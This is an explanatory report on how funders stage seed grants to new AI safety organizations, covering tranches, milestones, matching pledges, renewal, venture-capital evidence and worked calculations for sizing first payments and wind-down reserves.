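# Staged seed grants for new AI safety organizations: payments, milestones and renewal

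## What a staged seed grant is and who offers one

A seed grant is the first substantial grant to a new organization, and it usually covers the first 6 to 24 months. A funder who stages the grant pays part of the money at the start and decides on the rest once the organization has spent some or all of it. Venture capital investors and public research agencies have long financed uncertain projects this way. The practice is newer in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, and little has been written about it there.

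### New organizations and what their first money pays for

Most new AI safety organizations are a few people with a plan. Catalyze, which runs an incubation programme in London, introduced eleven of them after its winter 2024–25 round. Lyra Research had one founder, who wanted $100,000 for six months of work, mostly to run AI models. Wiser Human had two founders and wanted $400,000 to hire researchers and test safeguards on AI systems. More Light, which protects whistleblowers at AI companies, asked for around $700,000 for its first year. Several of the eleven had not yet decided whether to be a charity or a company.

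The first money goes mainly to the founders' salaries, then to computing and the first hires. Some of these groups need a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives grants on behalf of a project without charitable status.

A funder considering a request from a new organization has the founders' earlier work, some references and the plan. There is no research by the organization to read, no record of the founders managing staff, and usually no accounts. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research warned applicants that a grant to start a new organization would require more due diligence than other grants and have to meet a higher standard. (Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.) The basic case for staging is that much of what a funder would like to know, such as whether the founders can recruit,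 becomes clear only after someone has paid for the first months.

The calculations from here on use an invented non-profit with two founders. It spends $40,000 a month in months 1 to 6. From month 7 to month 18, it has four staff and a computing bill, and spends $80,000 a month. That comes to $240,000 for the first period and $960,000 for the second, or $1.2 million over 18 months. It spends four-fifths of the money after month 6, when the funder would know much more than at the start.

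### The terms

In a staged grant, the funder decides on later payments after the grantee has spent at least part of the first one. Each payment is called a *tranche*. A *milestone* is a result or event that both sides name in advance and the funder checks before making a later payment. The *gate* is the point at which the funder decides on that payment. A *check-in* is a scheduled conversation or report on progress that does not by itself decide a payment. Many funders who ask for reports have check-ins but no gates.

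*Renewal* means a new grant to the same organization after the first one ends, with or without conditions stated beforehand. *Payment in arrears* means the grantee incurs costs, claims them, and then receives the money.

*Runway* is the number of months an organization can operate on the money it holds. For the example organization, $240,000 lasts six months at the opening rate of spending and three months at the later rate, so hiring just before a gate shortens the delay it can survive. A *wind-down reserve* is money set aside to pay notice periods and close the organization in an orderly way if the funder says no at the gate.

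At a gate, the funder can make a *false stop*, which ends funding for a good organization that missed its milestone, or a *false pass*, which continues funding for a poor one that met it. *Legible output* is work whose existence and quality an outsider can check quickly, such as a paper, a benchmark or a hire. That makes it a convenient milestone, but not necessarily a good one.

### Five forms of staging

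In the most familiar form, the funder pays the grant in instalments as the grantee makes progress. Foresight Institute, a non-profit with research hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, may divide a large multi-year AI safety grant this way, releasing each later instalment once the grantee has completed and reported the previous milestones (*Guidelines and Policies*, 2025).

Much larger grants can also be staged. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million, about a third of the total, that depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. Resolution, formerly Sequent, is a new alignment research organization, and Coefficient Giving is its only initial funder. Both conditions concern the organization's capacity to use more money, not the quality of its research, which would be much harder to write into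 an agreement.

When a grant is paid in arrears, the grantee spends its own money first and risks not being reimbursed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, pays this way, based on milestone reports. A new organization without reserves has to find money to cover its costs until it is reimbursed.

A funder can also pay for a small first phase and then hold a competition for a large second one, as the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned to do in an AI safety funding call. A team can do everything it promised in the first phase and still lose the competition, because the funder compares it with other teams.

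Another type is a short grant with renewal expected but not promised. Open Philanthropy used this arrangement with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though MIRI was not a new organization. The grantee plans on the expectation of renewal, but the funder is free to decline.

In the last form, later payments depend on other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) offers matching pledges, which it pays only as the grantee raises money elsewhere.

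### Foresight Institute's terms

Under its 2025 guidelines, Foresight Institute normally paid each grant as a single lump sum and reserved tranches for larger, multi-year projects. At that time it was awarding $4.5–5.5 million a year for AI safety, typically in grants of $10,000 to over $300,000. Successful applicants had to supply an itemized budget and a final project plan before payment, and overheads could not exceed 10% of direct research costs.

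Every grantee reported twice a year on spending and outcomes, and compared its progress with the milestones agreed when the grant began. These reports were check-ins for most grantees, but for those paid in tranches they also helped determine whether the next payment was released. To receive it, a grantee had to have met its milestones and used the money "wisely", a word that leaves the institute a good deal of discretion. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, the public page for the same programme, is even less strict and makes later payments contingent on "progress", which need not mean a completed milestone.

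Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* call, which closed on 31 October 2026, still includes the tranche clause. Its typical grants are smaller, at $30,000 to $100,000, and brief updates at regular intervals have replaced the twice-yearly reports. None of the three documents specifies how large a project must be before the institute splits the payment, what share it pays first, or what happens to a grantee that misses a milestone for a good reason, so a founder would have to settle these points in the grant agreement.

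### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's pledges and speculation grants

SFF organizes grant rounds, so far mainly with money from Jaan Tallinn, an investor who co-founded Skype. In each round, a panel of evaluators called Recommenders estimates how valuable each further dollar would be to each applicant. Software turns those estimates into recommended sums, which Tallinn can adjust. An organization may receive its money in up to three parts, on different conditions.

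The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* sets out the rules for the conditional part (the S-Process is SFF's name for the evaluation just described). An applicant who wants a pledge chooses a matching rate between 0.25 and 4, a baseline sum as an ordinary grant, a target for outside donations, and a deadline. The software fills the baseline first, then allots a pledge of up to the rate times the target. Anything above that is added to the ordinary grant. In SFF's example, an institute asks for a $35,000 baseline and a rate of 2, and aims to raise $50,000, so its pledge cannot exceed $100,000. If the recommended total is $100,000, the institute gets $35,000 as an ordinary grant and a pledge of $65,000. If the total is only $20,000, all of it is an ordinary grant.

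To collect the match, the grantee sends in its donor acknowledgements after a quarter ends, and SFF verifies them before Tallinn pays. A grantee that partly meets its target still receives a partial match, subject to a minimum of $10,000 in matching funds per quarter. Donations from Tallinn, directly or through an entity he funds, do not count. The pledge is not legally binding.

Accepting these terms gives an application more weight, because the software counts the outside dollars a pledge should attract as part of the pledge's value. A lower rate earns more weight but leaves the grantee with more to raise.

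The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that matching pledges, in their first year, made up $8.83 million of the $34.33 million recommended and went to 29 recipients. A further $0.88 million counted both as pledges and as money awarded earlier. The smallest pledge was $20,000, to the Topos Institute, and the largest was $1.392 million, to MIRI. Twenty-two of the 29 recipients chose a matching rate of 1. Four chose 0.25, including the research organization FAR AI, which had to raise $2.876 million to claim its full $719,000. At their chosen rates, the 29 together needed about $15.4 million from other donors to collect their full pledges.

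AI Safety Camp, a training programme with a $110,000 matching pledge and a deadline of 31 March 2026, used the match as intended: it included the match in its public appeal and told donors that up to $50,000 of it remained. But a matching pledge tests whether an organization can persuade other donors, and deferring to those donors to some extent is one of the programme's aims, according to SFF. This gives established groups with a mailing list a large advantage over two little-known founders.

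Speculation grants work in the opposite order, with money first and evaluation later. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, about 40 people, called Speculators, had a combined budget of roughly $20 million in February 2025, and each could approve grants alone. An approval can come within a week of the request. The grant also guarantees the applicant a place in the next full round, where the organization is reviewed afresh. SFF subtracts the early payment from the amount recommended in that round. If the recommendation is smaller than the early payment, the organization keeps the full early payment. For example, the Secure AI Project already had a speculation grant of $520,000 when the recommendation in the 2025 round came to $383,000.

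The Speculator bears most of the consequences of a bad evaluation. In SFF's worked example, a Speculator with a $200,000 budget approves a $50,000 grant. The next round's evaluators judge it to be worth $33,000, measured against the most valuable dollar granted in that round. If Tallinn sets the overall multiplier at three, $99,000 goes back into the budget, bringing it to $249,000. If the evaluators had judged the grant worthless, nothing would have gone back and the budget would have stayed at $150,000. The grantee risks some damage to its reputation, but it doesn't have to repay the grant or meet any milestone.

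Live Theory, one of the eleven Catalyze start-ups, went through the whole system in 2025. The round's recommendation was $128,000, made up of a $30,000 speculation grant, a $28,000 ordinary grant and a $70,000 matching pledge. The pledge would match, dollar for dollar, what Live Theory raised by 31 December 2025, so more than half of the total depended on what it could raise in roughly three months.

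### What funders publish

By late 2026, only a minority of funders explained how they staged their grants, and public bodies, including AISI and ARIA, explained it best. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes detailed rules for its pledges but requires past grantees to submit a new application for further funding. For its 2026 round, with an estimated $20–40 million to distribute, it warned them that the evaluators change each time and that earlier support does not guarantee more.

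It is less clear whether Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, stages its seed grants. Its 2025 call, issued under its former name, invited requests for "seed funding for new research organizations". The call set out grant sizes, deadlines and due diligence, but its application rules did not mention tranches or renewal terms. The front page of *Project Tailwind*, its 2026 call for founders of AI safety initiatives, gives no sums or payment schedule. But Coefficient Giving does attach conditions to later money, as the Resolution grant shows. The outline of that grant is public because the grantee announced it.

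Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a joint call with Macroscopic Ventures that closed in October 2026, leads with its total funding of around $10 million and a final decision within eight weeks. For a smaller round, Brooks (2026), in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, asked grantees for brief public updates every quarter as check-ins, but the announcement doesn't mention tranches.

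Informal renewal is easiest to see on Manifund, a platform that gives individual experts, called regrantors, budgets to spend at their discretion. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists every payment. The regrantor Joel Becker made four grants to the explainer site AI Digest between July and December 2025, of $20,000, $10,000, $10,000 and $32,000. In April 2026 Becker gave Lyptus Research, an early-stage group in Sydney, $100,000 and $50,000 as bridge funding, and wrote that an earlier favourable judgement of its founder still held up. These grants are staged in effect, since a regrantor reassesses the group before paying again, but the list shows no milestones set in advance that a founder could have planned around. Incubators are no more explicit. Catalyze's introduction to its start-ups gives the sums they sought and says that some had found their first funding through its network of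 seed funders, but doesn't describe how those funders pay.

| Funder | Grant size | What it publishes about later money |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute, 2026 call | Typically $30,000–$100,000 | Lump sum as a rule; milestone tranches possible for larger multi-year projects |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 round | $15,950 to $2.035 million recommended | Rates, deadlines and claim rules for pledges; new application for any renewal |
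| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | Typically $50,000–$5 million | No tranche or renewal terms among the application rules |
| Coefficient Giving, Project Tailwind | No figure on the front page | No schedule on the front page |
| Astralis Foundation, 2026 call | Mostly $100,000–$2 million | Opening summary covers sums and decision times only |
| Brooks, grantmaking.ai round | $5,000–$50,000 | Quarterly public updates; no tranches mentioned |
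| Manifund, regrantors, 2025 cycle | $50 to $200,000 per grant | Payments and reasons after the fact; no conditions for further grants |

Foresight has published the clearest clause on paying grants in tranches (installments), but its typical grant is too small to need them. A grant at the top of the usual range in its 2026 call would fund the example organization for two and a half months of the first period. A request for $1.2 million is well within the range of Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, but the application rules did not specify whether the money would be paid at once or in parts.

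## Deciding whether to divide the money at all

Dividing a grant into stages may save a funder from paying for the later months of a poor organization. But the founders have to spend time preparing for a review, the staff cannot be sure of their jobs beyond it, and the funder may stop a good organization by mistake. Venture capital investors face the same tradeoff, and economists have studied many of their contracts, so venture practice is a reasonable place to start. However, grant funders lack several of the tools that make staging work for investors.

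### Why venture investors stage

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies, but they seldom pay for a company's whole development at once. *That Thing Venture Capitalists Do* (Berlin 1998) describes giving the founder only enough to reach the next stage, by which time one of the main risks should be resolved. Seed money might pay for a prototype, which would show that the design is feasible but not that anyone wants to buy it. If the company falls short, the investor can press for a new strategy, replace the managers or refuse further money. The power to refuse is valuable because losses are common. In the historical figures Berlin cites, more than a third of venture investments lost money and nearly 12% lost everything.

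Economists call this power an option to abandon. By paying for the first stage, the investor buys the right, but not the duty, to pay for the second. The option is worth most when the investor is very unsure and expects to learn a lot from the first stage, and worth nothing if they would fund the second stage whatever the first revealed.

Staging also protects investors when founders know more than they do about how the work is going, as is usually the case. Few founders volunteer to close their own company. Bienz and Hirsch (2005), in *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts*, review several theories of how staging helps. Founders with a strong project have less to fear from a later review, so their willingness to accept one is some evidence that the project is strong. The threat of closure may also make founders work harder. *Team Production in Venture Capital Investing*, which examines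 the start-up GO Corporation and its backers at Kleiner Perkins Caufield & Byers, treats the option to abandon a company as only part of the explanation for staging, because staging also gives both founder and investor reasons to put in effort. But a founder who expects the investor to demand tough terms at the next stage may put in less effort, and one who fears closure may make progress look better than it is.

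Neher's theoretical model in *Staged Financing* (1999) focuses on the founder's bargaining power. If an investor pays for everything at the start and the company's only real asset is the founder's skill, the founder can threaten to leave unless the investor accepts a smaller share of the profits. The investor has already spent the money and has little choice. Even a founder who intends to keep the original terms can't make that promise binding, so an investor may turn down a project worth financing. Staging eases the problem because the early payments create assets that keep some value if the founder leaves, and these serve as collateral for the later payments. If this is investors' main motive, they should stage more often where the founder's expertise is crucial and where the company has few tangible assets, but Bienz and Hirsch found little support for either prediction in their German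 data.

There is better evidence that investors stage funding more closely when they are less certain. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms and found that investors checked on companies more often in industries with fewer tangible assets, more research spending, and higher market-to-book ratios (a sign that much of a firm's value lies in expected growth). *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2003) tried the same measures on a smaller sample and found no significant effect. It did find that founders who had already taken a company public, or sold one to a public company, went roughly two to four months longer between rounds than other founders. In the German data, early-stage firms were 19% more likely to receive staged finance, although Bienz and Hirsch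 could not fully separate the effect of the investor's lack of information from that of the firm's immaturity.

*The causes and consequences of venture capital stage financing* (Tian, 2011) found that investors farther from a company financed it in more rounds, with less time between rounds and less money in each. These investors may be using frequent rounds to make up for seeing less of the company.

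On most of these measures, an AI safety start-up resembles the companies whose funding investors stage most closely. It is new, it does research, and nearly all its value is in its staff. But a funder who sees the founders every week can raise problems as they appear, and arguably needs fewer gates than a funder on another continent who relies on written reports.

### Successive rounds and tranches within a round

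Venture investors stage most of their funding, either through new rounds or through tranches within a round. In a new round, the investor and the founder negotiate the price and terms again, and the investor may decline to take part. A tranche is money the investor has already committed on agreed terms and will release when the company meets a stated condition. A new round is equivalent to renewing a grant. A staged grant that a founder signs at the start resembles only the tranche, which is much less common than a new round.

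Kaplan and Strömberg read the contracts for 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 companies between December 1986 and April 1999. The investors committed a median of $4.5 million per round and paid a median of $3.6 million when the round closed. They attached conditions to the release of committed money in 14.6% of all rounds and 20.4% of first rounds. In the other 85% or so, they paid what they had promised and relied on the company having to come back to them for another round. A few contracts were much stricter, and in two rounds the investors paid only 5% at closing.

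Investors tied committed money to specific actions in 8.9% of rounds, to financial results in 4.2%, and to other results, such as clinical tests or a patent, in 3.3%. The actions included hiring a chief executive, starting to develop new facilities, and completing a business plan that the board approved. Founders can largely control these actions, and investors can easily verify them. Resolution's conditional $52 million also depends partly on hiring.

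German investors used milestones more often than American investors did. Bienz and Hirsch studied 464 rounds in 290 firms between 1991 and 2004, using contracts that investors had submitted to KfW, a public bank that supports venture capital. About 70% of the cases involved staging. Of these, 59% used successive rounds alone, 24% combined rounds with milestones, and 17% used milestones alone. Milestones therefore appeared in roughly 29% of all cases, about twice the American share, even though Bienz and Hirsch counted a contract as using milestones only if at least a fifth of the investment depended on them. The share of staged deals with milestones rose from 14% before 1998 to 53% after 2000.

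Neither dataset runs past 2004, so neither is good evidence of how often seed investors use tranches now. The German figures suggest that staging depends on bargaining power as well as on uncertainty. Staging dipped during the boom of 1998 to 2000, which Bienz and Hirsch attribute to the large amount of capital then competing for few deals. A large funder in a small field faces no such competition for grantees. It can impose gates whether or not they are useful, and founders will probably agree.

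Tranches can still be better for a founder. Under the milestone contracts that Bienz and Hirsch describe, an investor must pay if the company meets the condition and cannot use the company's need for money to extract better terms. This protection should matter most to founders who would struggle to find another investor, and in the German sample, firms financed by milestones alone were less likely to have other financiers. If a company misses its milestone, the investor no longer has to pay but can still agree to fund it on new terms.

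Milestone contracts are hardest to write for very young firms, because nobody can specify useful milestones for their whole development. Bienz and Hirsch found that investors relied on milestones alone mainly in more developed firms, and combined them with later funding rounds in younger ones. An AI safety organization with two founders is like the younger firms. Its funder may be able to set a sensible condition for month 9 or 10 but not for month 18.

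### What a gate is worth

The example organization needs $1.2 million over 18 months. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 40% chance that it is good. A good organization that receives the full sum will produce work worth $4 million to the funder, and a poor one will produce nothing of value. The $4 million is the most the funder would pay for the work if success were certain. The funder can pay everything at the start, or pay $640,000, which lasts eleven months, and then decide whether to pay the remaining $560,000. In this example, if the funder stops after the first payment, that payment has bought nothing useful, and no other funder provides the rest.

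If the funder pays the full $1.2 million at once, the expected benefit is 40% of $4 million, or $1.6 million, which is $0.4 million more than the cost.

Suppose a review after the first tranche shows for certain whether the organization is good. The funder always pays the first $640,000 but pays the second tranche only 40% of the time, at an average cost of $224,000. The expected value rises to $0.74 million. The $336,000 improvement is the 60% chance of a poor organization multiplied by the $560,000 saved by withholding the second tranche. No review at this point can be worth more than that, so the funder and the founders together should spend no more than $336,000 on it, counting their time.

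Real milestones are far less accurate. Suppose that 70% of good organizations pass and 30% of poor ones do, and that the grant agreement is binding, so a miss ends the grant. There is a 28% chance that the organization is good and passes, which gives an expected benefit of $1.12 million, and an 18% chance that it is poor but passes anyway. The funder therefore pays the second tranche in 46% of cases, for an expected cost of about $258,000. Subtracting this and the first tranche from the expected benefit leaves an expected value of $0.22 million, a little over half that of paying the whole grant at once.

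| Arrangement | Good organizations that receive both tranches | Poor organizations that receive both tranches | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million at once | 100% | 100% | $0.40 million |
| Gate with a perfect signal | 100% | 0% | $0.74 million |
| Binding milestone, weak signal | 70% | 30% | $0.22 million |
| Binding milestone, fewer false stops | 90% | 30% | $0.50 million |
| Binding milestone, fewer errors of both kinds | 90% | 10% | $0.56 million |

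Passing the milestone raises the probability that an organization is good from 40% to 61%. But an organization that misses it still has a 22% chance of being good. Of every 100 organizations like this one, 54 would miss the milestone, 12 of them good and 42 poor.

At that point the funder has already spent the first $640,000 and cannot recover it. Spending another $560,000 is worthwhile because a 22% chance of $4 million is worth about $890,000, and it would be worthwhile at any chance above 14%. A funder could easily stop by mistake if it applied the 30% threshold that it needed at the start, when it still had the whole $1.2 million to spend. Using that threshold now would count the first tranche a second time.

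If 30% of poor organizations pass the milestone, good ones must pass at least 83% of the time for a miss to bring the chance that an organization is good below 14%. If a good organization were worth $10 million, that pass rate would have to be about 94%, because wrongly ending its grant would lose more value. A funder who believes that a few organizations in the field will matter enormously should therefore be slower to let one missed milestone end a grant.

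The loss comes from the binding rule. A funder free to decide after a miss would pay the second tranche, and would lose only the cost of the review compared with paying everything at once. In this example, missing one weak milestone justifies looking for further evidence but not ending the grant. A second bad sign, such as a founder who cannot explain the delay, would justify stopping if it were at least about 1.8 times as common among poor organizations as among good ones.

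All of these figures rest on assumptions, and the 40% is a guess that no funder can check before paying. Still, a 70/30 milestone of this kind would not help at any starting probability. Below about 28%, a miss would justify stopping, but the organization would not be worth funding to begin with, with or without the milestone.

### What a grant lacks

When a company misses a milestone but still deserves money, venture investors can provide it in return for a larger share of the company, as Berlin describes. Kaplan and Strömberg found similar adjustments written into the contracts themselves. Leaving aside clauses that depend on the founder staying, 18.8% of rounds had terms that changed the division of shares if a stated event occurred, and 19.2% had terms that changed the division of board seats. Both were more common than making committed money conditional. A grant funder has fewer options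 when a milestone is missed, because a grant has no share price to adjust. The funder can reduce the second tranche, but that reduces the amount of work it buys, and the choice is otherwise between paying and stopping.

Founders backed by venture capital also have more to gain financially from success than founders of non-profits. Those in Kaplan and Strömberg's sample typically had a claim to about 30% of their company's value, and some contracts gave them more if they reached a target. That potential gain made the threat of losing the next round easier to bear. The founder of a non-profit earns a salary and has no stake that could become valuable. Making later payments conditional threatens that founder with a loss while offering almost no extra reward, which may favour safe plans over useful ones.

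Investors also tend to know more when they decide whether to continue funding. In Berlin's illustration of a typical firm, the partner responsible for a company expects to visit about 20 times a year and to spend 110 hours in direct contact with its managers. Kaplan and Strömberg found that venture investors held most of the votes in at least 53% of rounds and a majority of board seats in 25%. Such an investor does not depend on a single milestone and can often tell a badly run company from an unlucky one. A grant officer who receives two reports a year and has no board seat has information much closer to the 70/30 signal in the example.

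Other investors provide a further safeguard in venture capital. The median round in Kaplan and Strömberg's sample included four venture firms, and a company refused by one could at least approach the others, although a refusal by an existing investor discourages new ones. In AI safety there may be no other funder to approach. If other funders supported half of the good organizations that the 70/30 milestone had wrongly stopped, the expected value would rise from $0.22 million to about $0.46 million, and the binding gate would do slightly better than paying at once. The two would break even if other funders supported 37% of these organizations, ignoring what those funders spend. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculators might act fast enough to save some of them, but they have less to spend than Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, and its refusal may influence them.

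In Kaplan and Strömberg's sample, 38.5% of the rounds went to companies with no revenue, so venture investors often decide without sales figures. The lack of a similar measure for safety research therefore separates grant funders from investors less than critics of the comparison might suggest. But investors can expect a market price to show a few years later who was right, and grant funders can't. A funder could run gates for a decade without finding out how many of the grants it stopped should have continued.

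Neher's problem hardly arises in a grant, because the funder of a charity has no claim on future profits for the founder to bargain down. In a weaker version of the problem, the founders receive all the money at once and then pursue a different project from the one they proposed, and the funder can do little about it. Grant terms that restrict how the money is used deal with part of this without a gate.

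Kaplan and Strömberg described venture contracts but did not measure whether the contracts improved the companies' performance. Their results show that experienced investors with their own earnings at stake consider conditional payments worthwhile in a minority of rounds. This is some evidence in favour of the practice among investors, but much weaker evidence for a funder who has none of the investors' other tools.

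### The case for paying at once

The example organization hires two people at the start of month 7. If the first tranche runs out at the end of month 11, the founders can promise the recruits only five months' pay. Someone with a secure job elsewhere may well refuse, and the organization could miss a hiring milestone because of the gate. With $1.2 million in the bank, the founders could offer a year. They could also abandon a failing research plan without first persuading the funder that the change was not an excuse.

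Reviews also take founders away from their work. Bienz and Hirsch list delays, late market entry and cost overruns among the drawbacks of staging in venture capital, though they think the parties can keep these small by planning the negotiation well. A company with a finance director may manage that, but in an organization with two founders, the people preparing for the review are usually also doing the research.

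The best-known evidence for large payments without conditions comes from the gifts of MacKenzie Scott, an American philanthropist who has given billions of dollars to non-profits, mostly in single gifts that they may spend as they choose. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which studies how donors work, surveyed and interviewed recipients over three years and published its third report on them, *Breaking the Mold*, in 2025. The median gift was about $5 million. Leaders generally said that the money had strengthened their organizations' finances and ability to carry out their missions. Most did not expect a sudden shortfall once the money was spent, which some other donors had worried about.

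These findings count against the idea that organizations waste money unless a funder releases it slowly, but they are much weaker evidence about research start-ups. Scott's advisers studied the organizations before offering them anything, and most already had staff, accounts and a record of work. Many provide services in fields such as education and health, where a larger budget can pay for more of an existing service. The results also rely heavily on reports from recipients, who were glad to have the gift, and a funder can't judge the quality of a new group's research from its leader's survey answers.

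Scott's method fits the arithmetic quite well, however. A funder that has done its research and puts the chance of a good organization at 80% would expect a value of $2 million from paying the example's $1.2 million at once. Even a perfect gate would add only $112,000, because it would have so few poor organizations to stop. The binding 70/30 milestone would reduce the value by about $750,000. Scott gave to the kind of organization for which staging helps least, so good results from those gifts don't show whether a funder should stage a grant to two founders with a plan and no record.

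Paying at once uses money that could have supported another organization, a cost that surveys of recipients will not capture. In the original example, a perfect gate would save $336,000, enough to fund another two-founder group for more than eight months at the opening rate of $40,000 a month. A funder should give this some weight if it has more good applicants than money, and less if it is struggling to spend its money well.

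### When to divide and when to pay at once

Staging makes most sense for an organization that the funder would otherwise reject. Without staging, the organization in the example is worth funding only if the chance that it is good exceeds 30%. With staging and a perfect signal after eleven months, the threshold falls to about 19%. An unproven founder with an unusual idea may fall between these thresholds, and would then realistically get either a staged grant or no grant. The funder needs some reason to think that the first stage will settle a question it cares about, such as whether an AI company will give the founders the access they need. It also needs time to investigate a missed milestone properly.

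The case for paying the whole grant at once is strongest when the grant is small. If a funder holds back half of a $100,000 grant, with the same 40% chance that the organization is good, a perfect gate would save $30,000 on average before the cost of the review, and a realistic one would save much less. On these figures, Foresight Institute's practice of paying most grants as a lump sum is sensible. Paying at once is also better when the funder already knows the founders' work well, or when it is the only likely source of money and has only a weak milestone to judge by.

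A middle option, which most venture investors use, is to pay a shorter grant in full and then make a fresh decision. It suits a funder who expects to learn a lot in the first year but cannot say in advance what would count as success. Its weakness is that the founders bear all the uncertainty about whether funding will continue.

If the funder can name a milestone, it can take on part of that uncertainty by promising the second tranche to an organization that passes and keeping the decision open for one that misses. The funder gives up little by making this promise, because in the example an organization that has passed has a 61% chance of being good, and the funder would want to pay it anyway.

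## Setting the size and date of each payment

A funder staging a grant must choose how much to pay first and when to decide on the rest. The decision date largely determines the size of the first payment, because that payment must cover the organization's costs until then and, if the funder stops there, the costs of an orderly closure.

### Working back from the decision date

Suppose the funder of the example organization wants to see six months of work and expects its review to take two months, so it decides at the end of month 8. By then the organization will have spent $240,000 in its first six months and $160,000 in the next two, for a total of $400,000. It will also have four staff who need notice if the funder ends the grant, so it needs a wind-down reserve of three months at $80,000 a month, or $240,000. The first tranche is therefore $640,000, or 53% of the whole grant, and the funder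 holds back $560,000.

Splitting the grant by a round fraction can leave the organization without enough money to cover staff notice periods. If the funder paid a third at the start, the $400,000 would run out on the day of the decision. To guarantee staff three months' paid notice, the founders would have to give notice at the end of month 5, before the review had opened and before the two recruits had started.

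Besides notice pay, the reserve covers final accounts and time to write up or hand over unfinished research. Three months of full spending is a cautious figure, because some bills stop as soon as the work does. If $20,000 of the monthly $80,000 goes on computing, the reserve could be $180,000 instead of $240,000, and the first tranche $580,000. The notice periods in the employment contracts are a better guide to the reserve than either figure.

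An organization that passes keeps the reserve and spends it on research. The reserve and the second tranche total $800,000, exactly enough for months 9 to 18. That leaves nothing to pay for closing the organization at the end, so the funder has to either add another $240,000 to the budget or decide on renewal by the end of month 15.

Late decisions also reduce the reserve, by $80,000 for each month of delay after month 8. A review that overruns by three months leaves no notice pay. To guard against this, the grant agreement can state the decision date and require the funder to pay for each month the decision is late.

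| Timing of the decision and the hires | Costs until the decision | Wind-down reserve | First tranche | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision at end of month 5, before any hiring | $200,000 | $120,000 | $320,000 | $880,000 |
| Decision at end of month 8, hires start in month 7 | $400,000 | $240,000 | $640,000 | $560,000 |
| Decision at end of month 8, hires wait for it | $320,000 | $120,000 | $440,000 | $760,000 |
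| Decision at end of month 11, hires start in month 7 | $640,000 | $240,000 | $880,000 | $320,000 |

A funder learns more by waiting to decide on the next payment, but once the hires have started, each further month adds $80,000 to the first tranche. Another gate at the end of month 14 would let the funder withhold only $80,000, because it would already have had to pay $880,000 for costs and $240,000 for the reserve.

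### Hiring before or after the gate

If the organization waits until after the gate to make the two hires, the first tranche falls to $440,000 and the funder holds back $200,000 more. With a perfect review and a 60% chance that the organization is poor, this saves the funder an extra $120,000 on average. The saving disappears if the delay reduces the $4 million value of a good organization's work by more than $300,000, or 7.5%. The delay is at least two months and probably longer, since people who accept an offer after the decision may have to give notice at their current jobs. The funder would also have to decide without seeing whether the founders can recruit or manage anyone.

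Hiring before the gate moves much of the risk onto the recruits, who join two months before the decision and can count on only five months' pay. The closest evidence on how research staff react to such uncertainty comes from American biomedical labs. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health, the R01, which usually lasts four or five years before the lab must apply for renewal. They looked only at grants that the agency renewed, and used tax records to track what happened to the staff. Between 2005 and 2018, the new money arrived more than 30 days late for over 20% of these renewals.

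In labs with a single R01 grant, a late payment raised by 3 percentage points, or about 40%, the chance that a staff member was no longer working in the United States. For graduate students and postdocs, the increase was 6.1 points. There was no effect on faculty, who had long-term contracts with their universities. Staff who stayed in jobs in the country earned 20% less than staff from labs without a late payment. Delays of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests that people start looking for other work early. One lab head recalled a technician who had already moved to a new job by the time the money came.

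The study covered existing employees, so it can't show how many people would turn down a job with a funding gate two months away. Recruits should be easier to put off, because they haven't yet given anything up to join. Labs with several R01s lost nobody to the delays, but the example organization has only one funder, so it is more like the labs with a single grant.

Founders can at least tell recruits exactly what they are offering. The reserve lets them offer posts "paid until the end of month 11 whatever the funder decides", which is better than "subject to funding". A funder could also guarantee the two posts for a full year. That would increase the first tranche by up to $280,000 and halve the amount held back, so it makes sense only if the right recruits would otherwise refuse.

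### Small first awards and longer grants

For decades, the US Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme has made small first awards and much larger second ones. At the Department of Energy in 2013, a Phase 1 award paid up to $150,000 for about nine months of work to test an idea. Winners could then apply for a Phase 2 award of up to $1 million over two years.

*Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) compared firms that narrowly won a Phase 1 award with firms that narrowly missed one. Officials ranked the applicants without knowing how many awards there would be, so firms just above and just below the cutoff should have been similar, and later differences between them can be attributed to the award. The award roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital, from 10% to 19% in an earlier version of the study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014).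 Howell's explanation is that the money paid for prototypes. The award probably did not work by signaling the firm's quality to investors.

*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) covered more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. Winning Phase 1 raised a firm's citation-weighted patents to about two and a half times what they would otherwise have been, and its number of employees by 19%. The youngest firms gained most. Among firms no more than two years old, winners obtained about 12 times as many patents as non-winners over the next three years.

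The larger Phase 2 awards achieved much less per dollar than the Phase 1 awards. They roughly doubled citation-weighted patents but had no measurable effect on employment, revenue or wages. In 2012 the department spent $38 million on 257 Phase 1 awards and $112 million on 111 Phase 2 awards. Howell calculated that moving all the Phase 2 money to Phase 1 would have paid for 750 more Phase 1 awards and multiplied the programme's effect on patents by about 2.5.

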